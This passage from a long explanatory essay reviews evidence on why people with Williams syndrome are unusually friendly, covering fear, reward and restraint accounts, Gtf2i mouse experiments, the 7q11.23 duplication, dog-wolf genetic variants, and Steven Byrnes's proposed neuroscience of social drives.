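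Ratings of temperament also support the fear account. *Shyness discriminates between children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome and Williams syndrome* compared 36 children with Williams syndrome, 55 with a deletion on chromosome 22 and 280 typically developing children. The children with Williams syndrome were the least shy, averaging 1.73, compared with 2.29 for typically developing children and 2.65 for those with the chromosome 22 deletion. But the three groups did not differ significantly in sociability, which on this questionnaire roughly means preferring company to being alone. This is some evidence against the reward account, although a rating of how much a child likes company only crudely measures how much the child would do to get it.

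*Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder*, a study of postmortem brains, found that fewer serotonin-carrying nerve fibres than usual reach the amygdala in Williams syndrome, and that more do in autism. TFII-I also regulates the gene for one of the serotonin receptors, so the deletion could plausibly affect social fear through serotonin. Nobody has yet shown that changing the serotonin supply would change how people with the syndrome feel about strangers.

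### What amygdala damage does

People with a damaged amygdala give some idea of what losing social fear does by itself. Capitão and colleagues summarise research in which these people were unusually friendly, had trouble recognising fear and anger, and judged faces as more trustworthy and approachable than other people did.

The best-known case is a woman researchers call SM, who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease. In one experiment, she had to indicate when an experimenter was uncomfortably close. Dureux, Zigiotto and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala*, report that she preferred a distance of 34 centimetres, about half the usual, and that closeness caused her no discomfort. In Lough's experiments, children with Williams syndrome similarly stood as close to a stranger as to a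 parent. Damage to the amygdala is unlikely to make company more rewarding, so SM's case suggests that losing wariness may be enough to make someone trusting and willing to stand close to others.

Williams syndrome only partly resembles the loss of the amygdala, though. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys that lost the amygdala soon after birth became more afraid of other monkeys and less afraid of objects, the reverse of the pattern in Williams syndrome. Since people with the syndrome have the deletion from conception, these monkeys should be a closer comparison than adults whose damage came later. The contrast is one reason the researchers suspect that the amygdala in Williams syndrome is poorly regulated, or even overactive, during development.

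People with Williams syndrome may also differ from people with amygdala damage in how quickly they notice a threat. Most people find an angry face in a crowd faster than a happy one. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, found the opposite in two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* (2017) found that fearful faces still stand out among neutral ones for people with Williams syndrome. The experiments used different emotions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people with the syndrome can quickly detect at least some signs of threat, and that any fault would lie in what happens after detection.

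Dureux and colleagues found a similar separation between noticing and responding in three men after surgery on one side of the brain. One had lost about 64% of his left amygdala, while the other two had lost tissue near the amygdala but almost none of the amygdala itself. All three let people come closer than ten men of similar age and education did. They could tell angry faces from happy ones, but this made no difference to the distance they chose, and one of them never stopped the approaching virtual faces. Damage to regions near the amygdala can therefore have the same effect as damage to the amygdala, so standing close to strangers is not a reliable sign that the amygdala is faulty.

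### Tests of restraint

Porter, Coltheart and Langdon (2007) make the main case for weak restraint in *The neuropsychological basis of hypersociability in Williams and Down syndrome*. They tested how well people with each syndrome recognised emotions, judged whom to approach and performed on tasks that depend on the frontal lobes. According to Little and colleagues, the people with Williams syndrome recognised emotions about as well as their general ability predicted and gave ordinary answers on the approach task, but their response inhibition was well below what their mental age predicted. Porter's team concluded that people with the syndrome know whom to avoid but can't stop themselves from approaching.

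Little and colleagues asked whether differences in restraint could explain why some children with Williams syndrome are friendlier than others. They tested 25 children aged 6 to 15, who first named pictures of suns and moons as fast as they could. The children then had to say "sun" for each moon and "moon" for each sun, which meant suppressing the obvious answer. They also rated photographs of strangers and named emotions.

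A computer program then sorted the children into groups with similar scores. The best solution had four groups. The four children in one group were the keenest to approach strangers and had the poorest restraint. Across the other groups, restraint also seemed to distinguish the children better than IQ did. But the program had used the restraint scores to form the groups, so the groups were likely to differ in restraint. The four keenest children also had the lowest IQs, and with so few of them, it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

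An earlier result from Capitão and colleagues contradicts the restraint account. They gave go/no-go tasks to 15 people with Williams syndrome aged 9 to 21 and to two typical groups, one matched for age and one for mental age. In a go/no-go task, participants press a key as fast as possible for common items and hold back for rare ones. In this study, participants had to press for 90% of the items, which builds a habit that is hard to interrupt. One version used the letters A and X. Three others used neutral faces for "go" and happy, frightened or angry faces for "no-go".

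People with Williams syndrome pressed the key by mistake no more often than either typical group, whether the items were letters or faces. They recognised angry faces as well as the typical groups did, but named frightened faces correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 85% and 91%. All three groups gave similar approachability ratings. By these measures, the participants with Williams syndrome could tell an angry stranger from a friendly one, preferred the friendly one and could hold back when told to.

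However, each version had only ten no-go items, so the test could easily have missed a moderate weakness. Participants also took it in a quiet room with a rule to follow. Capitão and colleagues acknowledge that someone can hold back from pressing a key and still fail to hold back when a friendly stranger says hello. They also criticise Porter's 2007 study for not directly comparing people with Williams syndrome to typical people on its inhibition task.

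In another go/no-go experiment, Mobbs and colleagues (2007) found that people with Williams syndrome were as accurate as typical people but slower. Brain scans showed weaker activity in the circuits connecting the frontal lobes to the striatum, a deeper region involved in starting and stopping actions. Perhaps people with the syndrome can hold back when they have enough time, as they do in a laboratory test, but they often have too little in conversation.

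The comparison with Down syndrome shows that weak restraint can't be the whole explanation. Porter, Gavria and colleagues, in *Neuroanatomical correlates of social approach in Williams Syndrome and down syndrome* (2022), compared 12 people with Williams syndrome and 11 with Down syndrome. The two groups had similar difficulty with inhibition, and people who knew them rated them as similarly trusting. Yet those with Williams syndrome scored higher on social approach, especially on the need to approach strangers and the drive to interact with them. If weak restraint were the main cause, the two groups should have scored about the same.

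The same study compared the sizes of participants' brain regions with those of 12 typical people. Only the people with Down syndrome had a larger amygdala than usual. Those with Williams syndrome had a larger inner part of the right orbitofrontal cortex. In both syndromes, approach ratings were related to the size of the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Earlier studies disagree about whether the amygdala is enlarged in Williams syndrome. A large amygdala evidently doesn't by itself produce the friendliness typical of Williams syndrome, since the Down syndrome group was less forward. The groups were too small to support more detailed conclusions.

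Weak restraint probably still contributes. It is common in ADHD, and in the survey by Ridley and colleagues, far more children with ADHD than typical children approached people inappropriately, though not as many as children with Williams syndrome. Weak restraint could therefore explain much of the inappropriate behaviour, but not the strong wish to approach strangers.

### Working for company

In people, there is less direct evidence about reward than about fear. In 2009, researchers at Stanford University found that parts of the amygdala responded more strongly to happy faces in people with Williams syndrome than in typical people. Medical Xpress' *Sociability traced to particular region of brain* (2009) reports that the response was also stronger than in people with developmental delays from other causes, so a general delay doesn't explain it. Happy faces may be more rewarding to people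 with the syndrome, or they may just seem more important or hold attention longer.

A later review, *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* (2012), found only two brain-imaging studies that were informative about reward in the syndrome, and neither had reported the response to happy faces separately. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) is closer to a direct test, and mainly found that people with the syndrome learn better when the feedback comes from a person. Strong social reward predicts this result, because a reward is roughly something that strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The result could also mean that they pay closer attention when a face is involved.

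The clearest evidence comes from mice that had to work for company. Martin and colleagues studied male mice missing one copy of Gtf2i, male mice with an extra copy, and the normal brothers of each. Every mouse learned to press a lever that opened a door for 15 seconds, letting it interact with another male through a wire grid. The number of presses needed then rose by three after every visit. The session ended when the mouse stopped pressing for five minutes, and the researchers recorded its breakpoint, the number of presses it had made for its last visit.

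| Mice | Average breakpoint for company | Presses for food when both rewards were cheap | Presses for company when both rewards were cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing one copy of Gtf2i | 46.6 | 198 | 136 |
| Their normal brothers | 23.9 | 330 | 113 |
| With an extra copy of Gtf2i | 26.0 | 212 | 117 |
| Their normal brothers | 28.2 | 261 | 114 |

The mice missing a copy were willing to work almost twice as hard for a visit as their brothers were (p = 0.023). But they also varied more, with a standard deviation of 31.4 compared with 13.6 for their brothers, so a few very persistent animals may account for much of the difference.

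In the second test, the mice had two levers, one for company and one for sweetened milk, and each reward always took three presses. All the groups preferred the milk. The mice missing a copy of Gtf2i used about 41% of their presses for company, compared with about 26% for their brothers, mostly because they pressed less for milk. They also pressed more for company (136 compared with 113), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

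When visits took little effort, the mice missing a copy made about as many as their brothers did, although the visits filled only about half of the hour. When visits took more effort, they kept working for them after their brothers had given up. Together, these results suggest that a person with a similar drive might not want company all day, but would be unusually reluctant to go without it. This is an interpretation, because Martin and colleagues used food only in the low-effort test and did not measure how hard the mice would work for it as the required effort rose.

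Weak restraint doesn't explain these results well. A mouse that had trouble stopping itself should press more for milk too, and these mice pressed less. They also took no longer than their brothers to learn the task, and they moved about an open box normally. Reduced fear is harder to rule out. If the normal mice found the stranger behind the grid slightly alarming, they would press less for a visit, and a mouse with less social fear would press more even if it enjoyed company no more than they did.

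The other test results fit a strong interest in company. During a 30-minute meeting, the mice missing a copy of the gene spent 138 seconds nose to nose with their partner, while their brothers spent 53. Unlike their brothers, they preferred the smell of female urine to water. They also lost interest in a young mouse after several meetings and regained it when a new one took its place. This suggests they could tell individuals apart, unlike the mice in which Ophir and colleagues removed the gene after birth.

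Normal mice usually prefer a corner with another mouse to one with an empty cup, but neither set of normal brothers did, which weakens the comparison. If something about the laboratory made them less sociable than usual, the mice missing a copy may seem more unusual than they are. The groups were also small, with 10 to 15 animals in each and 8 in one of the tests, and most of the mice went through the whole series of tests. Only males were tested, and male mice sometimes seek out other males to fight, so the effort might not reflect friendliness. The experiments also don't show whether females would behave the same way.

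The extra copy of Gtf2i had no clear effect. Mice with it worked about as hard for company as their brothers did and spent about as long nose to nose with a partner. In the corner test, they even preferred the other mouse, the opposite of what Martin and colleagues had predicted. Earlier work had found that the amount of TFII-I rises steadily with the number of gene copies, so mice with three copies should make about 150% of the normal amount. Sociability evidently doesn't fall steadily as the protein rises. Perhaps half the normal amount is too little for some process, while anything above normal makes no difference. With only ten mice carrying the extra copy, a modest effect could also have gone undetected.

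Martin and colleagues suggest that the gene may act through a pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, two regions central to reward. Both regions contain TFII-I, and in other experiments on mice, activity in this pathway predicted when one mouse would interact with another. But the team did not record from the pathway, and TFII-I is also present in the amygdala, where it could affect fear.

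### Interest in others without extra empathy

People with Williams syndrome often seem very moved by other people's feelings, so strong empathy may be why they approach others. In a 2026 mouse study, So and colleagues tested two simple forms of empathy. In one test, a mouse watched another receive electric shocks to its feet. Mice that see this tend to freeze as if they were in danger themselves, and to freeze again when they return to the same place a day later. In the other test, the researchers measured how much a mouse groomed and touched a partner that had just received shocks.

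Mice missing either half of the region froze as much as their normal littermates and comforted their partners as much. Those missing the half with Gtf2i are unusually sociable in other tests. Removing both copies of any one of four other genes in the region didn't change freezing either. At least in mice, a strong interest in others can apparently arise without any increase in shared distress or comforting.

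So and colleagues suggest that people with the syndrome may only seem more empathetic because they are less inhibited around others. Someone who rushes over to a crying stranger may feel no more than the bystanders who stay back. The experiment didn't measure inhibition, so it doesn't test that idea, but it does bear on social fear. A mouse that freezes when another mouse is in pain is responding to a signal of danger, and the mice missing one copy of Gtf2i responded normally. If losing that copy weakened every kind of social fear, they should have frozen less. But there were only 12 of these mice and 9 littermates, and neither strain was missing the whole region deleted in Williams syndrome, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

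### How the accounts combine

The three accounts are compatible, and small changes in reward and fear can add up to a large change in behaviour. In the invented example, if company became twice as rewarding, a person would approach 39% of dangerous strangers instead of 23%. Halving the person's fear of danger would have the same effect. Together, the two changes would raise the share to 57%, and lapses in restraint would raise it further.

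*What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* also describes several coexisting differences, but divides them into strong social drive, unusual emotional sensitivity and a tendency to notice people more than other things. Reward and fear may be particularly hard to separate. A child who enjoys meeting strangers will meet more of them and find that most are harmless, so strong reward could gradually weaken fear. Low fear could also strengthen reward, because the child will have more enjoyable meetings and may come to want more of them.

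Weak restraint is the least likely of the three to explain what makes Williams syndrome distinctive. People with Down syndrome have similar trouble holding back but less drive to interact with strangers, and the go/no-go results conflict. More likely, weak restraint makes it harder to resist a wish to approach, whatever the source of that wish. This fits Fisher's training results, in which participants who knew exactly what to do still went along with some strangers.

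In people, the brain scans and shyness ratings best support the idea that social fear is weaker. But weaker fear doesn't easily explain why toddlers with the syndrome stay unusually close to their own parents, or why mice missing one copy of Gtf2i work so hard to reach another mouse. Those findings suggest that company is more rewarding. The most likely explanation is therefore a somewhat stronger social drive combined with reduced fear of strangers, with poor restraint adding to the effect in many people. The stronger drive is less certain than the reduced fear, because the best evidence for it comes from 14 male mice, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of how hard people with Williams syndrome will work for company.

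## Do extra copies of the genes make people less sociable, and what do dogs show?

People with 7q11.23 duplication syndrome have three copies of the region that is deleted from one chromosome in Williams syndrome. If the number of copies controls the strength of social fear or the social drive, they should be unusually wary of others or unusually uninterested in them.

Losing and gaining a copy of the region have opposite effects on some traits. Losing a copy of the elastin gene narrows the aorta, while GeneReviews' *7q11.23 Duplication Syndrome*, a clinical reference entry updated in 2021, reports a widened aorta in 46% of people with the duplication. But a missing copy and an extra copy both tend to lower intelligence, and the median IQ with the duplication is 85. Sociability could follow either pattern.

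### Anxiety and autism in children with three copies

In *Children with 7q11.23 duplication syndrome*, Mervis, Klein-Tasman and colleagues (2015) assessed 63 children aged 4 to 17, a large group for such a rare condition. Half had social phobia, an intense fear of being watched or judged. Selective mutism, in which a child can talk but consistently stays silent in some settings, such as school, affected 29%. Separation anxiety disorder, severe distress at being apart from a parent or carer, affected 12.9%.

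Those results fit the dial, but others don't. Of these children, 53% had phobias of particular things, the typical anxiety of Williams syndrome. Nygaard and colleagues contrast those phobias with the social and separation anxiety of the duplication, which makes the two conditions look more opposite than they are. About 35% of the children had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That is lower than the 65% reported in Williams syndrome, but an extra copy of the genes clearly doesn't give children unusually good restraint.

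Most children with the duplication are not autistic, although Shepelev and colleagues write that it leads to autism. In *Autism Spectrum Symptomatology in Children with 7q11.23 Duplication Syndrome*, Klein-Tasman and Mervis (2016) used several methods to assess autism in 63 children, probably the same ones. About 40% were classified as autistic based on an interview with their parents, which relies heavily on memories of the child's early years. In a standard observation session, 25% scored on the autism spectrum. A specialist who weighed both kinds of evidence diagnosed autism in 12 children (19%).

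Sixteen of the 25 children the interview classified as autistic therefore did not get the diagnosis. Klein-Tasman and Mervis suggest that late speech and extreme shyness may have influenced what parents reported. A child who is too frightened to answer a question can seem uninterested in answering.

Shyness and poor speech probably don't account for the remaining autism diagnoses. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, children with limited speech were less likely to be diagnosed than children who spoke in longer sentences. Klein-Tasman suspects that autism is easier to notice in a child who can hold a complex conversation, so some children with the duplication may be diagnosed late.

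A rate of 19% is still well above that in the general population. But autism is also common in people with the deletion, and it should be rare in them if it were the opposite of the friendliness in Williams syndrome. Studies using the same kind of observation session have put 30% to 35% of people with Williams syndrome on the spectrum, compared with 25% here.

### Who gets tested

All these rates depend on which children doctors test. GeneReviews notes that most people with the duplication learn of it during an evaluation for developmental delay, intellectual disability or autism. A quiet child who does well at school has little reason to have a chromosome test. Estimates of how common the duplication is run from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 20,000 people. Even the lowest estimate would mean about 3,000 people in a country of 60 million, yet by 2021 medical reports had described only a little over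 150 people worldwide. Doctors don't publish every case they diagnose, but a gap that large suggests most people with the duplication never learn they have it.

This selection inflates the autism rate most directly, because suspected autism is a common reason for genetic testing. Social phobia rarely leads to testing by itself, so its rate should be inflated less, although a child who won't speak at school might well see a specialist about speech. The true rate of social phobia among everyone with the duplication is probably below 50%, but selection is unlikely to explain all of the reported rate.

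Relatives who also have the duplication could give a fairer picture. About 27% of people diagnosed with it have a parent who has it too, and testing the families of diagnosed children finds adults who were never referred for difficulties of their own. Mervis, Klein-Tasman and colleagues assessed 12 such adults. Parents are still a biased sample, though, because severe social anxiety makes it harder to find a partner and have children.

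A smaller group of children in Rome had a noticeably different profile. In *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome*, Dentici, Bergonzini and colleagues (2020) psychologically assessed nine children whom doctors had referred mostly for delayed development, language problems or possible autism. Seven had an anxiety disorder. None met the full criteria for social phobia, although the clinicians noted that five had symptoms that fell short of the criteria. Parents of four children described socially disinhibited behaviour, and two of those four hugged people they didn't know. One of the two alternated between hugging and holding back, and the other also had generalised anxiety.

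Dentici and colleagues therefore doubt that the duplication is the opposite of Williams syndrome. Their sample is tiny. The children's average IQ was 72, well below the median in the American group, so general difficulty in learning social rules may explain some of the hugging. They also had no test designed to measure disinhibition. Even so, children who hug strangers don't fit well with the idea that an extra copy simply reduces sociability.

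### Separation anxiety and extra copies of GTF2I

The best evidence that social behavior shifts with the number of gene copies comes from separation anxiety. Mervis and colleagues (2012), in *Duplication of GTF2I results in separation anxiety in mice and humans*, found it in 30% of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication, but in under 5% of those with Williams syndrome. The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior* gives the counts as 8 of 27 and 9 of 214. About 60% of parents of children aged 18 months to 5 years with the duplication said their child got too upset when separated from them, compared with about 18% of parents in the Williams syndrome group.

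The 30% figure is probably too high. The 12.9% in the 2015 study also represents eight children, but from a sample more than twice the size. The lower rate may partly reflect the teenagers in that sample, who usually mind less about being away from their parents, but small groups also produce extreme percentages by chance.

To see whether GTF2I could be responsible, the researchers bred mice with one to four copies of Gtf2i. They separated eight-day-old pups from their mothers and counted the pups' ultrasonic calls. Pups with extra copies called more than pups with one or two. This tests the gene better than the human comparison does, because the children had an extra copy of every gene in the region.

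Missing their mother may not be the only reason the pups call. In the thesis *Effect of Gtf2i Gene in Anxiety*, an injection of salt water changed mouse pups' calls and stress hormone levels by an amount that depended on how many copies of the gene they had. The thesis suggests that the gene may affect sensitivity to pain. If so, some of the extra calling could be a reaction to handling.

More importantly, separation anxiety and sociability don't respond to the gene in the same way. Adding copies made pups call more, but Martin and colleagues found that mice with an extra copy worked as hard for company as their normal brothers. Losing a copy made mice work harder for company, but separation anxiety is about as common in children with Williams syndrome as in other children (under 5% in both, which leaves little room for a decrease). If a single mechanism controlled both traits, both should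 change whether copies are added or lost.

Children with partial duplications offer another way to test the role of GTF2I. *DNA methylation profiles in individuals with rare, atypical 7q11.23 CNVs* (Strong, Mervis and colleagues, 2023) describes three. A boy with an extra copy of only a few genes in the middle of the region had average social skills and social motivation. A girl with extra copies of most genes in the region, but only the first part of GTF2I, also had average social skills. The third child, whose duplication included all of GTF2I, had social phobia and the social difficulties typical of the full duplication.

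The second girl's case is nearly the reverse of that of Subject 5889, who had lost nearly every gene in the region except GTF2I and was not over-friendly. But half of children with the full duplication don't have social phobia. If each of these three children had a 50% chance of social phobia regardless of GTF2I, there would be a one-in-eight chance that only the child with the extra GTF2I had it. The second girl was also only four, so social phobia may not have had time to develop.

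The same study found that the deletion and the duplication do change the chemical tags on DNA in blood cells in opposite directions. People with altered copy numbers of GTF2I or GTF2IRD1 show much of the same change. The girl with the incomplete GTF2I had tags like those of children with the full duplication, but not their social difficulties. Opposite changes in these tags evidently don't guarantee opposite changes in behaviour.

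### Fear of people or lack of interest in them

A child who stands silently at the edge of a birthday party may not care about the other children, or may want to join in but be too afraid. If people with the duplication lacked interest in others, that would suggest the genes set how rewarding company is. If they were mainly afraid, the genes would more likely set how threatening other people seem.

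Most of the evidence points to fear rather than indifference. Social phobia was more than twice as common as an autism diagnosis in the American children. Separation anxiety is also hard to reconcile with indifference, since the child is upset that someone has left. Dentici and colleagues found that the children in Rome did not seem disengaged from other people. Their average scores were 69 for everyday social skills and 53 for communication, on a scale where 100 is typical.

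There is some evidence for low social interest. Strong and colleagues note that children with the full duplication, unlike the boy with the shorter one, typically score outside the average range for social motivation on a parent questionnaire. But that scale also includes questions about shyness and inhibition, so a frightened child who longs for friends could get a poor score. An effort test like the one Martin and colleagues gave to mice, with familiar company as the reward, would better separate low interest from fear.

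The fear may not come directly from the genes. GeneReviews reports speech delay in everyone with the duplication and a speech sound disorder in 83%. Velleman notes in *Relations Between Selective Mutism and Speech Sound Disorder in Children* that some people have suggested such disorders cause selective mutism and social anxiety. Children have good reason to dread speaking to classmates who can't understand them. Comparing children with the duplication to others with equally severe speech problems would show how much of the anxiety those problems don't explain.

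Social phobia also isn't quite the opposite of the fearlessness in Williams syndrome. It is mainly a fear of embarrassment, whereas people with Williams syndrome seem to lack wariness of strangers who might be dangerous. Someone could lack that wariness and still worry about what others think, as Fisher's participants did when they said that refusing a stranger would seem rude.

The duplication therefore gives moderate support to the idea that gene dosage affects social fear, with less fear at one copy and more at three. It gives little support to the idea that dosage also controls the strength of the social drive, because gaining a copy doesn't seem to weaken that drive, even if losing one strengthens it.

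### Measuring friendliness in dogs and wolves

Researchers can study dogs to learn whether differences in the same region can make healthy animals friendlier. An early hint came from a comparison of dogs from 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves. According to *The sociability spectrum*, a review of deletions and duplications that affect social behaviour, one of the places where their DNA differed most was in the gene WBSCR17, near the dog counterpart of the Williams syndrome region.

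vonHoldt, Shuldiner and colleagues (2017), in *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability*, then looked for a link with behaviour. Monique Udell of Oregon State University tested 18 dogs and 10 captive wolves that were used to people. In one test, each animal tried to lift the lid of a puzzle box to reach a piece of sausage while a person was in the room, and Udell recorded how much it turned to the person. She also measured how much the animals sought contact with familiar and unfamiliar people, as Princeton University's *Researchers identify a common underlying genetic basis for social behavior in dogs* (2017) describes.

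The dogs spent more time near people and paid more attention to them. In TheScienceBreaker's *Survival of the friendliest*, three of the researchers add that wolves usually solved the puzzle quickly and soon ended their greetings. The person often distracted the dogs, and some dogs clamoured for attention when ignored.

A pet dog that turns to a person beside a closed box may be asking for help with the sausage, because it has learned that people open things. This makes turning to a person an imperfect measure of social drive. Greetings are a better measure, but they also depend on how the person behaves. Dolan (2025), in *New research complicates the story of dog domestication*, reports on a study in which dogs greeted people more affectionately and submissively than wolves did, but the people also behaved differently towards the dogs and the wolves.

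### The variants linked to friendliness

Most of the DNA differences that vonHoldt's team examined were transposons, short pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into new places. Shepelev and colleagues report that the team found 89 such variants in and around the region and reliably linked four of them to attention to people. Princeton describes several of the links as strong.

The links are tentative because they come from only 28 animals. If researchers tested 89 irrelevant variants at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, four or five would appear linked to behaviour by chance, so the links need a much stricter test or confirmation in other animals. Any variant that is common in dogs and rare in wolves will also correlate with friendliness across the two species, even if it doesn't affect behaviour. Differences among dogs are therefore more informative than differences between dogs and wolves.

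The resemblance to Williams syndrome is also less close than it first seems. Two of the four variants are in WBSCR17. *The sociability spectrum* describes that gene as typically deleted in Williams syndrome, but Shepelev and colleagues place it outside the usual deletion, so most people with the syndrome still have both copies. A third is in GTF2I. TheScienceBreaker places the fourth in GTF2IRD1, but a later study places it in POM121.

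In dogs, the version of GTF2I without the insertion is the one linked to friendliness, as Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*. Friendly dogs do not have fewer copies of the gene. News reports often say that insertions make dogs friendly while deletions make people friendly, which is wrong for GTF2I.

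Tandon and colleagues examined brainstem tissue from six elderly male dogs, three with one copy of the insertion and three without it. In the first group, the DNA folded so that the insertion touched a stretch near the start of GTF2I. These dogs also seemed to include one section of the gene, exon 18, more often when making its protein, but that result narrowly missed the study's threshold after the researchers corrected for the many sections they had tested. GTF2I was equally active overall in both groups. The insertion, which is the friendlier version, may therefore change the form of the protein, but there is no sign that it halves the amount, as the human deletion does.

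The genes around this region can't account for all of dogs' sociability. Tandon and colleagues cite estimates that genetic differences explain about 23% of the variation in how dogs interact with people. For willingness to make contact, the share was 38% in German shepherds and only 3% in Rottweilers. vonHoldt told Princeton that her team had not found "a 'social gene'". The dog studies suggest that variation near GTF2I may influence friendliness, but they provide little evidence about whether reward or fear has changed.

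### BAZ1B and human self-domestication

Another gene in the region, BAZ1B, connects Williams syndrome to a broader theory of domestication. Tame animals of many species share features such as floppy ears and patchy coats. In a long experiment, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for low aggression towards people, and after several generations some had drooping ears, dog-like tails and a bark. One explanation is that breeding for calm animals may favour weaker development of the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that form skull bones, pigment cells and the part of the adrenal gland that releases adrenaline. Weaker development would also change the animals' looks.

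BAZ1B helps neural crest cells migrate, so its loss might explain both the typical facial features and the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome. Some researchers go further and propose that humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive companions. *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* describes Williams syndrome as showing exaggerated features of this self-domestication.

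BAZ1B is unlikely to be the main cause of the friendliness, based on people with partial deletions. Subject 5889 had lost a copy of it and wasn't over-friendly. Strong and colleagues describe a boy who had lost BAZ1B but kept GTF2I, and he had neither the typical face nor the usual social difficulties. A girl in the same study had kept BAZ1B but lost GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, and she did have the typical face. BAZ1B could still contribute when other genes are also missing, but these cases lend little support to the broader theory about human evolution.

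### Why the same friendliness can be safe or dangerous

Friendliness that puts a person at risk can help a dog. vonHoldt's team suggests that wolves less wary of people could scavenge near settlements and so leave more offspring. Later, people fed and bred the friendly ones. Today a pet dog can approach strangers at much less risk than a wolf near hunters can, because its owner decides which strangers it meets, steps in when a meeting goes badly and pays the vet.

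In the invented example of strangers with safety scores, each meeting with a safe stranger counts as a gain of 1 and each meeting with a dangerous one as a loss of 1. The ordinary person approaches anyone who scores above 0.75, and the friendlier person approaches anyone who scores above −0.25.

| Share of strangers who are dangerous | Ordinary person's average gain per stranger | Friendlier person's average gain per stranger |
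|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The friendlier person does worse than the other when half of all strangers are dangerous, and better when one in ten is. When about 18% are dangerous, the friendlier person's lower threshold is the best possible. An error of excess is therefore a mismatch between a drive and its surroundings, so the same level of drive could be too high in one town and too low in another.

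Dogs that leave human care may suffer from such a mismatch. The review *The Australian dingo* cites research suggesting that feral dogs in Italy remained less observant and responsive than wild animals need to be, as if they still lived in the safer world of people.

The right amount of friendliness also depends on a dog's job. TheScienceBreaker reports that up to half of dogs in training for service work fail, and too much or too little sociability can be the reason. A dog that greets every passer-by may make a good pet but a poor guide dog. Tandon, Ressler and colleagues (2019) propose in *Homozygosity for Mobile Element Insertions Associated with WBSCR17 Could Predict Success* that the variants in WBSCR17 might help identify suitable dogs.

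The comparison has limits, because owners keep dogs safe largely by controlling their lives, and many adults with Williams syndrome want more independence than that. They also move between places where nearly everyone is kind and places where some people aren't, so no fixed level of friendliness would suit them everywhere.

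## What does the syndrome show about where human values come from?

Everyone is born with some inclination to seek company and some capacity for wariness, and no single level of either suits every setting. In Williams syndrome, losing one copy of a few genes seems to change both. This suggests a broader argument about values, the things people care about for their own sake, such as a friend's happiness or fair treatment.

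### The argument in steps

On this view, human social values come from a few innate drives combined with learning. Genes shape the drives, so a change in those genes can alter whom a person trusts and seeks out. Williams syndrome looks like an example of this. If so, people's values depend partly on innate drives that could have been different. Each drive can also be too strong or too weak.

Williams syndrome is a problem for an extreme version of the main rival idea, that children take their values from the people who raise them or work them out by reasoning. If that version were right, two children of similar ability in similar families would come to trust much the same people, whatever their genes. But up to the age of seven, children with Williams syndrome are more forward with strangers than children with Down syndrome, although both sets of parents presumably teach much the same rules.

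Learning matters too. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes an experiment by its psychologists in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. Experience affected whom the participants cared about, but only because something already felt rewarding to them.

Twin studies suggest that genes affect some kinds of kindness more than others. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* summarises research finding that genes contribute to how much concern children show for someone in distress and how readily they comfort people, but not to how much they share, cooperate or help. "A few innate drives plus learning" may therefore describe comforting better than it describes sharing.

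### Byrnes's account of sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a detailed account of what the innate drives might be, which he hopes to use in designing safe AI. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, learns almost everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows a genetic plan and produces the signals that make food rewarding and pain unpleasant.

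Social drives are harder to explain than hunger because each brain builds its own concepts, so genes can't contain an instruction such as "feel good when Ahmed is pleased". Byrnes suggests that the brainstem instead has crude detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. When one fires, attention jumps to the person and, for a fraction of a second, away from one's own bodily feelings. If the idea of pain or delight comes to mind at that moment, it is probably because the other person seems to feel it, so the innate circuits can treat the signal as information about that person. With experience, just thinking about someone can set off the same reaction.

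Two other quantities determine the reaction. The first tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, so a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. The second is arousal, the brief surge of alertness that comes with anything important. It multiplies the reaction, so a boss's disappointment usually hurts more than a neighbour's.

Byrnes calls the reward a person gets from a friend's happiness "Sympathy Reward". When the friend is thinking about that person, the same circuit produces "Approval Reward". Eye contact triggers the detectors strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit therefore often fires in people when someone else is pleased or displeased with them, and they learn to want to be liked. This is a possible mechanism for the approval drive.

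In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes drives from desires. A desire is a learned idea, such as world peace or a nap, that was in mind just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. People unlearn it if it stops predicting reward. If he is right, an unusual drive keeps shaping what a person wants throughout life. It could also weaken lessons that go against it, which may be part of why rules about strangers are hard to keep.

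Byrnes is confident about the division between learned and innate parts of the brain, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". For instance, he doesn't know exactly where the friend-or-enemy signal is. His account shows how a genetic change could alter values, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

### Errors over who counts

Byrnes argues that sympathy can go wrong in two ways. People may fail to feel it for someone whose welfare matters, as many did for slaves, or they may feel it for something that has no welfare, such as a teddy bear. He calls these false negatives and false positives.

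False negatives can happen because people don't think about the sufferer, don't see them as a person, regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe they are fine. People also have an incentive to make this mistake, because sharing someone's pain is unpleasant and looking away is often the easiest way to stop. Byrnes thinks that wanting to seem compassionate is one thing that keeps people from always looking away.

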